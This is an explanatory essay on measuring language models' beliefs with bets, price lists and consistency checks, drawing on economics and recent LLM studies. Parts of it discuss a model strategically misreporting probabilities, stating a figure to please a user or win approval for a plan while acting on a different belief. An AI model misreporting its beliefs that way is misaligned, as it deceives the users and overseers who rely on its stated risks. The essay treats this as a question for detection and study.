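# Price lists and choice-consistency tests for AI beliefs: what they show about confusion and strategic misreporting

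## Inferring a belief from choices instead of asking for it

Belief elicitation measures how likely someone thinks something is. The simplest method is to ask for a number. Economists often instead offer a person bets or trades and infer the probability that would explain which ones the person accepts. In the last few years, researchers have tried both methods on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A hospital that uses a model to decide whom to test for kidney disease, for example, would like to know whether the risk figure the model gives is the one that drives its recommendation. Showing that a model deceived someone also requires some idea of what it believed, because to deceive people is to mislead them knowingly, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

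The belief a model states can differ from the one inferred from its choices. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that says an event has a 60% probability and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1, which wins two points if the event happens and loses one point if it does not. At 60%, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. It is worth taking at any probability above one third, so the model's stated belief does not explain its refusal.

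A model that thinks an event is 60% likely might still refuse a bet that risks one point to win two if the event happens. The refusal may be random, since software picks a model's words partly at random, and the same model might accept on the next try. The model may also have misread the bet as risking two points to win one. At 60%, that bet loses 0.2 points on average, so refusing it is correct. Risk aversion could also explain the refusal. If losing one point matters more than one and a half times as much as winning two, a respondent who believes the event is 60% likely should decline. A respondent may also already have a stake in the event. A farmer whose crop depends on rain benefits little from a bet that pays out when it rains, and might prefer to bet on drought, whatever the forecast.

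The remaining possibility is that the 60% is a misstatement. A model that believes the event has a 20% chance would lose 0.4 points on average by betting, so it refuses. It reports the higher figure because doing so serves some goal, such as pleasing the user or getting a plan approved. The 60% could also be honest and the refusal staged. One refusal is not enough evidence to distinguish these explanations.

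### Degrees of belief as bets

The idea that the bets a person accepts show how strongly they believe something is about a century old. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it was published only in 1931, after his death. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician and actuary, independently developed a similar theory and published first, in 1930, according to the book chapter *The subjective theory*. Ramsey held that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until someone says how to measure it. De Finetti's *On the Probability Concept* (1933) starts from how people use their sense of what is probable to reason and manage their affairs in ordinary life.

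Someone who will pay at most 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow has a degree of belief of 0.6 in rain. In general, if the ticket pays S and the highest acceptable price is Q, the degree of belief is Q/S. The prices must also follow the rules of probability, because a bettor whose prices break them can end up with a set of bets that loses money whatever the weather.

The calculation works only if money measures value, so that losing 60 cents matters to the bettor exactly 60 times as much as losing one cent. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Ramsey and de Finetti took the value of money as given and derived probabilities, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later took probabilities as given and derived how much a person values each outcome. The American statistician Leonard Savage derived both from choices alone in a 1954 book.

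In Savage's system (*Foundations of Statistics*, 1972), an act is a list of what will happen in each possible state of the world, and a person ranks the acts. The ranking has to obey certain rules, including transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and the sure-thing principle (states in which two acts have the same result should not affect the preference between them). If the ranking obeys all the rules, then by Savage's theorem the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, the sum over all states of the probability of the state times the value of the result. Keeling and Street (2024) note in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that the theorem yields exactly one set of probabilities. The scale of value is fixed apart from its zero point and unit, much like temperature.

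*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes offering a person either a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true. A person who picks the first thinks P is more likely. The prize is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on what the person believes and not on how much they value a dollar. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what an agent wants or believes from its choices rather than its statements.

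Inferring a belief from choices is useful mainly because people can overstate a probability to an interviewer without losing anything, but they lose money on average if they bet on the overstated figure. Payment can also make a direct question safer. Under the Brier score, the experimenter pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it does not, where x is the stated probability. Someone who believes 60% expects 76 cents from stating 60% and only 67 cents from stating 90%, and no other figure has a higher expected payment than 60%. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when respondents do best by answering truthfully.

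None of this lets anyone check a measured belief against the actual belief, because beliefs are unobservable and asking about them may shape them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, report that researchers who study people therefore often judge a method by how well the beliefs it produces predict what people later do. This standard also works fairly well for machines.

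### What "belief" means for a language model

Many people object to using the word "belief" for language models. In Jessica Hullman's (2026) satire *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker who mentions the beliefs of language models faces so many objections that the speaker switches to "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", and finally "pseudo-probability vectors" before time runs out. In the comments, Hullman accepted that nobody should use the word casually about chatbots. But decision theory has no other usual name for the probabilities an agent brings to a decision.

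Here, a model's belief is the probability that best predicts how it answers and acts on a question, and its report is the probability it states when asked directly. Neither term implies anything about inner experience. This definition of belief draws on interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind that goes back to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, among others. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its behaviour well enough.

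A clock is predictable but has no beliefs, so predictability alone is too weak a test. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, adds that the prediction must rely on a recognisable kind of reasoning, in which the system does roughly what a rational agent with that information would do. Without such a standard, we could learn nothing about beliefs from behaviour, because some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences fits any behaviour. At one extreme, Wilder imagines an agent so disordered that its response in one situation doesn't help predict its response in another, and nobody could usefully credit it with beliefs. At the other extreme is an agent that perfectly maximises expected utility. People and models fall somewhere between the two.

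Smolin and Wilder framed this as a statistical question. They treated a model's belief about each case as one hidden number between 0 and 1, and its answers to 16 different prompts as noisy readings of that number. If the number inferred from some of the answers predicts the others, the word "belief" is useful. It did for the most capable models they tested, but the fit was much poorer for weaker ones. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) make an argument from language in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They consider models that coin a new name for something. Human text never used the name that way, so the name cannot have got its reference from there. They argue that beliefs and intentions explain the case more simply than any account of the model as a copying device.

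Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They use probes, which are small separate models that take those numbers as input and predict whether the network treats a sentence as true. They count an internal pattern as belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards.

- Accuracy: the pattern should be right about matters on which the model ought to know the answer.
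- Coherence: it should respect the rules of probability and survive rewording, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: one way of reading the pattern should work across subjects, for the locations of cities as well as for arithmetic.
- Use: the model should draw on the pattern to produce its output. Researchers can test this by altering the pattern and seeing whether performance drops.

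Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own to identify a model's beliefs. Earlier probes had looked accurate, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is too easy to satisfy, since a pattern that marked what most Westerners believe would be about as coherent as one that marked what the model believes. The same should hold for behaviour, where a model that consistently answered as if it were some imagined person could look coherent without reporting its own belief.

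The working sense of belief drops the search for beliefs inside the network and keeps the criteria of coherence and use, which outsiders can test from a model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, partly because models did not plan far ahead or act in the world. That reason applies less to the agents of 2026 than to the chatbots of 2024. Their remark about use holds up better. They noted that true beliefs help a system that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform, though the two will behave differently. A model's output therefore depends on its aims as well as its beliefs.

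Sceptics deny that any of this is belief. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and in the process humans came to track the truth, at least in some domains. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that models plausibly have no such intentions. If that is correct, a model's "60%" is not an assertion and would be hard to call a lie. It could still predict what the model does next, which is all the working sense of belief requires. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their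 results and still deny that models believe anything.

Keeling and Street argue that even if models do have degrees of confidence, the usual measurements may not detect them.

### A model as a respondent

Their worry starts with how a model produces an answer. For each new piece of text, or token, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. If x_k is the score of token k, its probability is

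p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the user picks. Suppose "accept" scores one unit higher than "decline" and no other token is in play. At T = 1 the model takes the bet 73% of the time. At T = 0.2 it takes it more than 99% of the time, and at T = 2 about 62%. Nothing in the network has changed, yet the experimenter has made it look resolute or wavering. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling that does not cut off the unlikely tokens. Even so, they see no established reason why the spread of answers should mirror confidence. If 95 runs out of 100 name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, it does not follow that the model is 95% sure.

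A single stated figure is thus one of many the model could have given. The experimenter can repeat the question thousands of times if the budget allows. The model doesn't tire, and in the standard set-up it starts each conversation from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. With people, a question about probability can affect the bet they make afterwards. Yamin and colleagues avoid this by asking for the probability in one context window (the text available to the model during a conversation) and for the decision in another.

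A model that gives 60% in one conversation and refuses the bet in another had no chance to notice the conflict, because it never saw both answers together. The two answers may not even reflect the beliefs of a single believer. Wilder asks whether beliefs belong to the network, to the network with a particular set of instructions, or to the network plus a whole conversation. Smolin and Wilder tested this on two models by letting each reason about a case five separate times and asking for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case was due to which stretch of reasoning preceded them. Two conversations may therefore disagree because the reasoning in them led to different beliefs, and an observer who compares only the final answers could mistake this for noise or strategic misreporting.

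Payoffs are also odd for a model, because it cannot collect a winning bet. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about money if it could. Yamin and colleagues therefore assume nothing specific about what a model values. In most experiments the bet is imaginary and the "choice" is more text, open to the same influences from training as the stated probability.

### Confusion, misreporting and honest error

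Confusion here means inconsistency that comes from noise, misreading, poor calculation or sensitivity to wording, and that serves no goal. Strategic misreporting means giving answers that depart from the respondent's belief because the departure serves a goal it has in that context. Saying that a model has a goal, like saying that it has a belief, is only an assumption that helps to predict what it does.

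Confusion and strategic misreporting both differ from being wrong. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats truth as the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective, but it can still be sincere and consistent with everything else the model does. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain profile have kidney disease. A model is sincerely mistaken if it gives such a patient a 60% chance of having it however the question is worded, and recommends tests and accepts bets to match. It is confused if it answers 60% to one wording and 25% to another, in a pattern that benefits nobody. If its decisions fit 20% throughout, and it states 60% only to users who have said they want the test, strategic misreporting becomes a serious possibility.

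Finding the first kind of error requires comparing the model's figures with what happened to the patients, but incoherence can be found without knowing any outcomes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. A model can pass that test and still be badly wrong about the world, or fail it even though its average forecast is good.

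Yamin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model talks to users, may lead it to state systematically distorted probabilities. Such distortion could be either confusion or strategic misreporting. If a model moves every probability it states towards 50% in all contexts, its reports will conflict with its decisions in a regular way, but this still counts as confusion because it serves no goal. The pattern is strategic if it appears only where an honest figure would lose the model something, such as a user's approval.

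## How a price list measures a probability

A price list replaces the single bet with a series of bets. In each row, the respondent chooses between a fixed option and an alternative that improves from row to row. The row where they switch to the alternative, called the switching point, shows roughly how much they value the fixed option. A single bet shows only whether a belief is above or below one threshold, but a switching point places it between two.

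Economists developed these lists to measure attitudes to risk. A forerunner, *Attitudes toward Risk* (Binswanger, 1980), asked the heads of 240 rural households in India to pick one coin toss from a menu. One option paid 50 rupees whichever side came up, another paid 30 for heads and 150 for tails, and the riskiest paid nothing or 200. The menus also included an option that no one who disliked risk had reason to take, such as 20 or 160 rupees, which has the same average as 30 or 150 but a wider spread. In a typical round about 10% of players picked an option like that, so some carelessness was visible even in a very simple task with real money.

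Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, used a list of ten rows that many later experimenters copied. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both options have a 10% chance of their higher payment. The chance rises by ten percentage points per row, until the last row offers a certain $2.00 against a certain $3.85. Someone who cares only about the average payment chooses A in the first four rows and then switches to B, because A's average payment is 16 cents higher in row 4 and 18 cents lower in row 5. Someone whose utility grows with the square root of the money chooses A in the first six rows. About two thirds of the participants chose A more than four times. When Holt and Laury multiplied the payments by 20 and paid in cash, that share rose to about four fifths, but multiplying imaginary payments made no significant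 difference.

Holt and Laury told participants the chances of each payoff and explained them as throws of a ten-sided die, so the switching point could measure only attitude to risk. To measure a belief, the experimenter has to offer a bet on an event whose probability the respondent must judge.

### Certainty equivalents and matching probabilities

Let E be an event such as rain tomorrow, and let the fixed option be a bet that pays "$100 if E". In a certainty-equivalent list, the respondent chooses between this bet and a sure amount of money that rises down the list. The choices yield the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount the respondent values as much as the bet. In a matching-probability list, the respondent chooses between the same bet and "$100 with chance q", where q rises down the list and a die or a computer settles the outcome. The choices yield the matching probability,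 which is the q at which the respondent values the two options equally.

Here is how someone would fill in both lists if they thought E was 60% likely and their utility was the square root of the money.

| Row | Sure sum | Choice | Known chance of $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | bet on E | 0% | bet on E |
| 2 | $10 | bet on E | 10% | bet on E |
| 3 | $20 | bet on E | 20% | bet on E |
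| 4 | $30 | bet on E | 30% | bet on E |
| 5 | $40 | sure sum | 40% | bet on E |
| 6 | $50 | sure sum | 50% | bet on E |
| 7 | $60 | sure sum | 60% | either |
| 8 | $70 | sure sum | 70% | known chance |
| 9 | $80 | sure sum | 80% | known chance |
| 10 | $90 | sure sum | 90% | known chance |
| 11 | $100 | sure sum | 100% | known chance |

The bet has an expected utility of 0.60 × √100 + 0.40 × √0 = 6. A sure sum of x dollars has a utility of √x, so the respondent is indifferent at $36. An experimenter who assumes the respondent is risk-neutral will divide $36 by $100 and record a belief of 36%, which is 24 percentage points too low. A risk-neutral respondent who believed E was 36% likely would fill in the sure-sum column the same way.

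The experimenter could correct the figure if they knew the utility function, since √36 / √100 = 0.60. They could estimate that function with another list in which the chances are known. But Holt and Laury's participants grew more cautious as the stakes rose, so a correction estimated from choices over a few dollars may be wrong when the stakes are a few hundred.

The matching-probability list needs no correction. The respondent is indifferent when

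0.60 × u(100) + 0.40 × u(0) = q × u(100) + (1 − q) × u(0)

and as long as $100 is better than nothing, the only solution is q = 0.60. The function u can have any shape, because both options offer the same two outcomes and differ only in how likely the good one is. Healy and Kagel describe a version with 100 rows, which they credit to Holt and Smith (2016). It sets "$8 if X = 1" against $8 with a chance of 1%, then 2%, and so on. With so many rows the switching point gives the belief to within about a percentage point, while the eleven rows in the table can only place it somewhere between 50% and 70%.

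The result depends on two assumptions: the respondent always prefers a greater chance of the prize to a smaller one, and they have no other stake in E, unlike the farmer whose crop depends on rain.

### When people dislike unknown odds

The equation also relies on respondents treating a 60% chance they have estimated the same as a known 60% chance. Many people don't, and would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it lowers the matching probability below the respondent's own estimate.

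*Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) describes, among other models, a standard one in which the respondent has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The respondent values each bet at the probability in the range that is worst for that bet. Suppose the range for rain is 50% to 70%. The worst case for a bet on rain is a 50% chance of rain, so the matching probability is 50%. The worst case for a bet on a dry day is a 70% chance of rain, so the matching probability is 30%. The two matching probabilities add up to 80% instead of 100%.

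An experimenter who ran only the list about rain would record 50% and have no sign that anything was missing. Also running the list about a dry day reveals the gap, which in this model equals the width of the range. The midpoint, 60%, is then a reasonable single figure, though calling it the respondent's belief is the experimenter's choice.

Schmidt proposes another way to find the range. The respondent divides lottery tickets between E and its opposite at several odds. Someone with a single probability in mind should put every ticket on one side, except at the exact odds where the two sides are equally good. Someone who splits the tickets at two or more odds is hedging against not knowing the probability. In a small laboratory experiment, participants treated the German stock exchange and another person's move in a prisoner's dilemma as almost as ambiguous as an urn with an unknown mix.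 The problem therefore extends beyond artificial urns and could well affect the kinds of events people want to measure beliefs about.

### Paying for one row

Experimenters usually pay for one row, drawn at random after the respondent has completed the list. Paying for every row would encourage people to choose combinations instead of judging each row separately. Healy illustrates this with one choice between a left shoe and an apple and another between a right shoe and a banana. Someone who prefers fruit to a single shoe might still choose both shoes if they will receive both. In a financial example from Ohio State University, a person who hates risk picks a stock over a treasury bill every time, because many stocks together may be quite safe. If a price list paid for every row, each bet on E would increase the amount of money that depended on E, and a cautious respondent would swap some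 of those bets for known chances.

Paying for just one row removes this motive. An answer matters only if the experimenter draws its row, and then the respondent gets what they chose there. So they do best by choosing the option they prefer in each row, as if that row were the only one.

Misreporting reduces the expected payment only slightly. Suppose someone who believes 60% fills in the eleven-row list as if they believed 85%. They take the bet in the rows that offer known chances of 70% and 80%, giving up 10 and 20 points of winning chance respectively. Averaged over the eleven rows, the loss is 2.7 points, or $2.73. Answering as if the belief were 75% costs only 91 cents. Another reason to misreport can easily outweigh losses this small.

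Healy, Azrieli and Chambers (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, proved that paying for one random problem is essentially the only incentive-compatible scheme if the experimenter assumes only that people never choose dominated gambles, which are clearly worse than an available alternative. *Explaining the BDM*, a guide to a family of procedures that includes price lists, adds that respondents need not maximise expected utility unless they treat the whole list as one large gamble and work out its overall chances.

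Some people seem to combine the rows. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019) gave online workers a choice between a risky lottery and a sure payment, sometimes alone and sometimes inside a list. The workers took the lottery significantly more often inside the list. This makes sense for someone who especially values certainty, because a list that pays only one row of eleven turns the sure payment into a one-in-eleven chance of that payment. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt also found large differences in apparent attitudes to risk when they changed only the payment rule.

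Brown and Healy (2018), in *Separated decisions*, found that random payment failed when participants saw all the rows together in a list, and worked when they saw the rows in random order on separate screens. The separate screens also produced more switching back and forth, which the list had apparently masked. Brown and Healy argue that this inconsistency must come from the participants' own preferences, since the payment rule didn't encourage it.

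Random payment can also hide ambiguity aversion. Someone might fill in one list of bets on rain and another of bets on a dry day. If the experimenter draws the paying row only after the weather is known, betting in both lists gives them some protection whatever the weather. *Randomize at your own Risk* compares drawing the paying choice before and after the uncertain event is settled. People who reason backwards from whatever happens first should look more averse to ambiguity when the experimenter draws the choice first.

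Respondents must also understand that honest reporting is in their interest, so a payment rule that is correct in theory doesn't guarantee honest answers. *Belief Elicitation*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, studied a rule that, like a matching-probability list, is supposed to work whatever the respondent's attitude to risk. Participants reported a probability that the experimenters had already told them, so errors were easy to spot. When the experimenters explained the incentives in full, more than 40% of the reports were wrong.

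### Lists that adapt to the answers

An experimenter could save time by asking only the rows needed to find where a respondent switches. One way is to raise the alternative step by step and stop at the switch. Another is to start in the middle and halve the remaining range after each answer, which finds a belief to within a percentage point in about seven questions instead of 100. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows that both shortcuts can make misreporting profitable, because the answers then determine what the experimenter offers next.

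Suppose a respondent thinks E is 60% likely. The experimenter offers known chances of 10%, 20% and so on in place of a bet on E, stops when the respondent accepts one, and then pays for one of the questions asked so far, drawn at random. An honest respondent stops at 70%. Six of the seven questions then pay the bet, which the respondent thinks has a 60% chance of winning, and one pays a 70% chance, so the average chance of winning is 61.4%. If the respondent refuses until the experimenter offers 100%, nine questions pay the bet and one pays the prize for certain, which raises the average to 64%. The respondent therefore does best by holding out to the end, and the experimenter records a belief above 90%.

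Halving the range has the same weakness. Echenique and Prasad consider seven possible sure sums, which could be $10, $20 and so on up to $70, and a respondent who values the lottery at $30. If the respondent answers honestly, the experimenter offers $40, then $20, then $30. The respondent takes the $40, keeps the lottery over the $20, and takes the $30. If the respondent pretends to value the lottery at $50, they turn down the $40, so the experimenter offers $60 and then $50, and they take both. The three possible payments are then worth $30, $60 and $50 to them, instead of $40, $30 and $30.

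Echenique and Prasad can fix the step-by-step version for certainty equivalents. If the chance of paying for the last question falls steeply enough as the questions go on, a respondent gains from overshooting by about one step but no more. The experimenter can then subtract the overshoot. This works because respondents with different certainty equivalents still give different answers, even though none are honest.

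Subtraction doesn't work when a search covers several outcomes, such as rain, snow and sunshine, and the experimenter pays based on the last question. Whatever respondents believe, they do well to claim that the last outcome is almost certain, because the experimenter will then offer them a large sure sum instead of a bet on it. People with very different beliefs make the same false claim, so the experimenter can't infer their beliefs from it.

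Their solution changes the questions. For each candidate belief, they construct a bet whose payout is proportional to the probability the belief assigns to the outcome that happens, divided by the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. A respondent expects the most from the bet built on their own true belief. At each step, the experimenter offers the bets for two candidates that fit all the answers so far, then discards the candidates that the new answer rules out. Only the last choice pays, and by then an honest respondent is choosing between two bets that are both close to the best one for them, so answering dishonestly to change the later questions can gain them very little.

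The simpler protection is to fix all the rows in advance and ask every one. This takes more questions, but it also gives the experimenter a full set of answers to check for consistency.

### The switching-point check

Anyone who prefers a known 50% chance to the bet on E should also prefer a known 60% chance. A consistent respondent therefore switches from the bet to the known chance at most once and never switches back. If someone switches back and forth, which economists call multiple switching, the list gives no clear probability for them.

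The check catches almost all random answers. Eleven rows with two options each allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns. Only 12 are consistent, because the respondent can move to the alternative at any of the eleven rows or never move at all. Someone who flips a fair coin in every row has a 12 in 2,048 chance of passing, or about 0.6%. Two of the 12 consistent patterns are still suspicious. In one, the respondent prefers no chance of winning to a bet on E, and in the other, the respondent prefers the bet to $100 for certain. If the experimenter rejects these too, the coin-flipper's chance of passing falls to 10 in 2,048, or about 0.5%.

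The consistency test is much worse at catching small amounts of noise. A respondent who believes the probability is 60% but makes a random mistake in one row out of 20 still passes about 63% of the time. A respondent who flips a coin in three neighbouring rows around the switch, and is sure of every other answer, passes half the time.

The check also cannot detect an error that is the same in every row. Someone who picks a false probability and answers every row as if they believed it will switch exactly once. A single switch therefore shows that one probability could explain the answers, but not that the respondent believes it. Some experimenters ask only for the row at which the respondent wants to switch. This makes inconsistent answers impossible, so the list no longer tests consistency.

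### Why people switch back and forth

Most people choose consistently. In Holt and Laury's experiment, 28 of 212 participants (13%) switched back from the risky option to the safe one in the first list, and 14 (7%) did so in the last. The rate was about 5.5% when the experimenters paid 50 or 90 times the original amounts in cash, and between 8% and 10% when the payments were imaginary. Even those who switched back usually had a clear dividing point with a few stray answers on either side, which suggests that they had a preference and made occasional mistakes rather than choosing at random.

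Inattention probably accounts for many of the slips. In *Multiple Switching Behavior in Multiple Price Lists* (Bruner, 2007), an experimenter read some participants a short script before the usual written instructions, stressing that only one decision would determine their earnings and that a single mistake could be costly. With the script, multiple switching fell from 13.3% to 2.3% in a list that varied the chance of winning, and from 25.8% to 6.7% in one that varied the prize. The groups had only 31 and 45 people, so the first drop is a difference between about four multiple switchers and one.

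Indifference is another possible cause of multiple switching, since someone who doesn't care which option they get in several rows may answer those rows arbitrarily. Andersen and colleagues (2006) let participants say they were indifferent, and 24.3% did so at least once, while only 5.8% switched more than once. Bruner objects that a script about payment should have no effect on indifferent people. This objection isn't decisive, because a warning to be careful might also lead indifferent people to break ties more consistently.

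People may also misunderstand the task. In *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, Yu, Zhang and Zuo (2021) found evidence that participants misunderstood the list format in particular, and their nudge reduced multiple switching and improved decisions. The effects of changing the format are hard to predict, however. In *Probability versus Reward*, Bruner found slightly less multiple switching when the rows were in random order (none in one list and 7.84% in the other) than when they were in ascending order (2.83% and 9.43%). But Brown and Healy found more multiple switching when they shuffled the rows and put them on separate screens.

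Some people vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries with known odds and repeated the questions. When other questions separated the repeats, 90% of participants changed at least one answer, which forgetting could explain. But 71% also changed an answer when they faced the same question three times in a row and knew in advance that they would. Of these, 79% said they had done it deliberately, often to hedge. Nearly all the variation came in questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In some questions participants could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once.

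In a later experiment closer to a price list, reported in *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva let participants choose in every row to have chance decide between the two options. Most participants did so in most of the questions, over a wide range of values. When either option is acceptable to a respondent across such a range, an ordinary list forces them to express it as a single row or as a string of switches. Such switching serves a goal, so it isn't confusion in the sense used here. It isn't misreporting either, because the experimenter has already told everyone the odds.

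Researchers disagree about how common this is. Coricelli tracked mouse movements in a similar design and reproduced the main results. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked the same questions 20 times and found that some people always mixed their answers while others never did. The mixers carried on even when a single draw settled all 20 choices, so they weren't just expecting their luck to alternate. By contrast, Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment, registered in June 2025, in which less than 15% of the observations fitted a real preference for mixtures and about 75% fitted ordinary random variation in choice. The reasons people give in a questionnaire may be partly invented afterwards, so Adeney's result is a good reason not to take the 79% at face value.

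The pattern of switches can help somewhat to distinguish these causes. Chew, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple-switching behavior in choice-list elicitation of risk preference*, divided multiple switching into regular and irregular. People with more irregular switching were more likely to choose options that were plainly worse, which suggests error. Those with more regular switching were more likely to randomise deliberately when a question was repeated. An experimenter who excludes everyone with more than one switch removes both groups.

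Keeping only the people who switch once doesn't guarantee good answers. Yu and colleagues found poor decisions among people who switched once and among people with relatively high cognitive ability. In *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, Jack, McDermott and Sautmann treat never switching as another sign of frequent error, though it passes the usual check. In their data from South Africa, the order of the questions also shifted the answers enough to distort conclusions about what people preferred. Such a shift can move a switching point without creating a second one.

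## Price lists given to language models

Most price lists that researchers have given to language models measure attitudes to risk. The prompt states every probability, so the model doesn't have to estimate any. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), for example, uses lottery questions from surveys of people. In the Sydney survey, each of nine questions offers a choice between a fixed payment and a gamble, and the text states the gamble's probabilities.

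Price lists that state the probability of winning reveal little about what a model believes, but they are a good way to test whether price lists measure beliefs accurately. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which here are points in a game, not pieces of text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens on average. An experimenter who assumed risk neutrality and divided 7.57 by 20 would record a belief of 38%, although the prompt had given the chance as 50%. In a list about rain or kidney disease, the prompt would not state the probability, so the experimenter would have no figure to check the result against.

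### From a switching point to a choice curve

A person usually fills in a list once. A model can answer each row 50 times in 50 separate conversations, and the experimenter can record how often it took the sure amount. Plotted against the sure amount, these shares form a choice curve, which normally climbs from near 0% to near 100%. Mikaelson and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the shares, which can be written as

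P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − c) / s))

where x is the sure amount, c is the amount the model takes half the time, and s sets how gradual the climb is. The experimenter treats c as the certainty equivalent. The share reaches 75% when (x − c)/s equals ln 3, and 25% when it equals −ln 3, so the middle of the climb is 2 ln 3 × s wide, or about 2.2 times s.

Suppose the sure amounts run from 5 to 15 tokens and c is 9.5. If s is 0.1, the model takes 9 tokens less than 1% of the time and 10 tokens more than 99% of the time. If s is 1, it takes 9 tokens 38% of the time and 10 tokens 62% of the time. The certainty equivalent is the same in both cases, but with s at 1, a single pass through the eleven rows would show one clean switch only about half the time. The other passes would look like multiple switching, even though the probability of taking the sure amount rises smoothly with its size. Repeated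 sampling can therefore distinguish noise around a stable switching point from the lack of a stable switching point.

For a choice curve, the switching-point check requires that the share of sure choices never fall as the sure amount rises. Small dips happen by chance, so Mikaelson and colleagues count a dip as a violation only if the share drops by more than five percentage points and more than 2.25 standard errors. In their pooled analysis, they also discard curves on which the model takes a sure amount equal to the gamble's worst outcome or turns down one equal to its best.

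A steep curve means that a small improvement in the sure amount changes the answer almost every time. A shallow curve may mean that the model is close to indifferent over a range of amounts, or that the experimenter has averaged two steep curves. If a model switches at 8 tokens when the gamble comes first and at 11 when the sure amount comes first, the pooled curve sits at 50% between those points and looks like near-indifference. For this reason, Mikaelson and colleagues hold the order fixed when they measure steepness.

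The steepness of the curve also depends on the temperature the experimenter sets. For a model that answers at once, without reasoning, doubling the temperature doubles s but leaves the certainty equivalent, c, unchanged. Steepness may also depend on the task. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports similar curves that relate a model's decisions to its beliefs about a risk. The position of a model's curve carried over from one task to another, but its slope did not.

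People's choice curves usually rise gradually. Most of the leading models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested instead switched abruptly, always gambling at one amount and never at the next. The exceptions were Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all from Chinese developers, which switched gradually in several settings.

### The twenty-token gamble

In the basic test of stability, Mikaelson and colleagues offered a choice between a sure amount of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, otherwise nothing. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens across eleven rows, and they ran each row 50 times. They then varied details that should not affect a real preference, such as the order of the options, the format of the answer, and whether the rows appeared together in one conversation or in separate ones.

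The prompt also had 37 structural variants, which kept its information but changed its form, for instance by writing "5 in 10 times" for 50% or by imitating a game-show host or a drill sergeant. Another 31 semantic variants kept the wording and added a sentence. The added sentence was sometimes irrelevant ("It is a Tuesday"), but in other variants the model read that a poker group would see its answer or that the tokens converted into computing credits. A respondent could reasonably change its answer if the tokens became worth something, so not every shift under these variants is a fault.

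The results for four leading models, all in tokens, were as follows.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows together or apart | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

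The first line of the table gives standard deviations, and the others give the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents, so higher numbers mean a less stable model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the highest figure on every test, yet Mikaelson and colleagues write that it is "substantially more stable than the other models on both measures". The rest of their paper treats Opus 5 as unusually sensitive to context, which agrees with the numbers, so this sentence is probably a slip caused by calling a measure of spread "stability".

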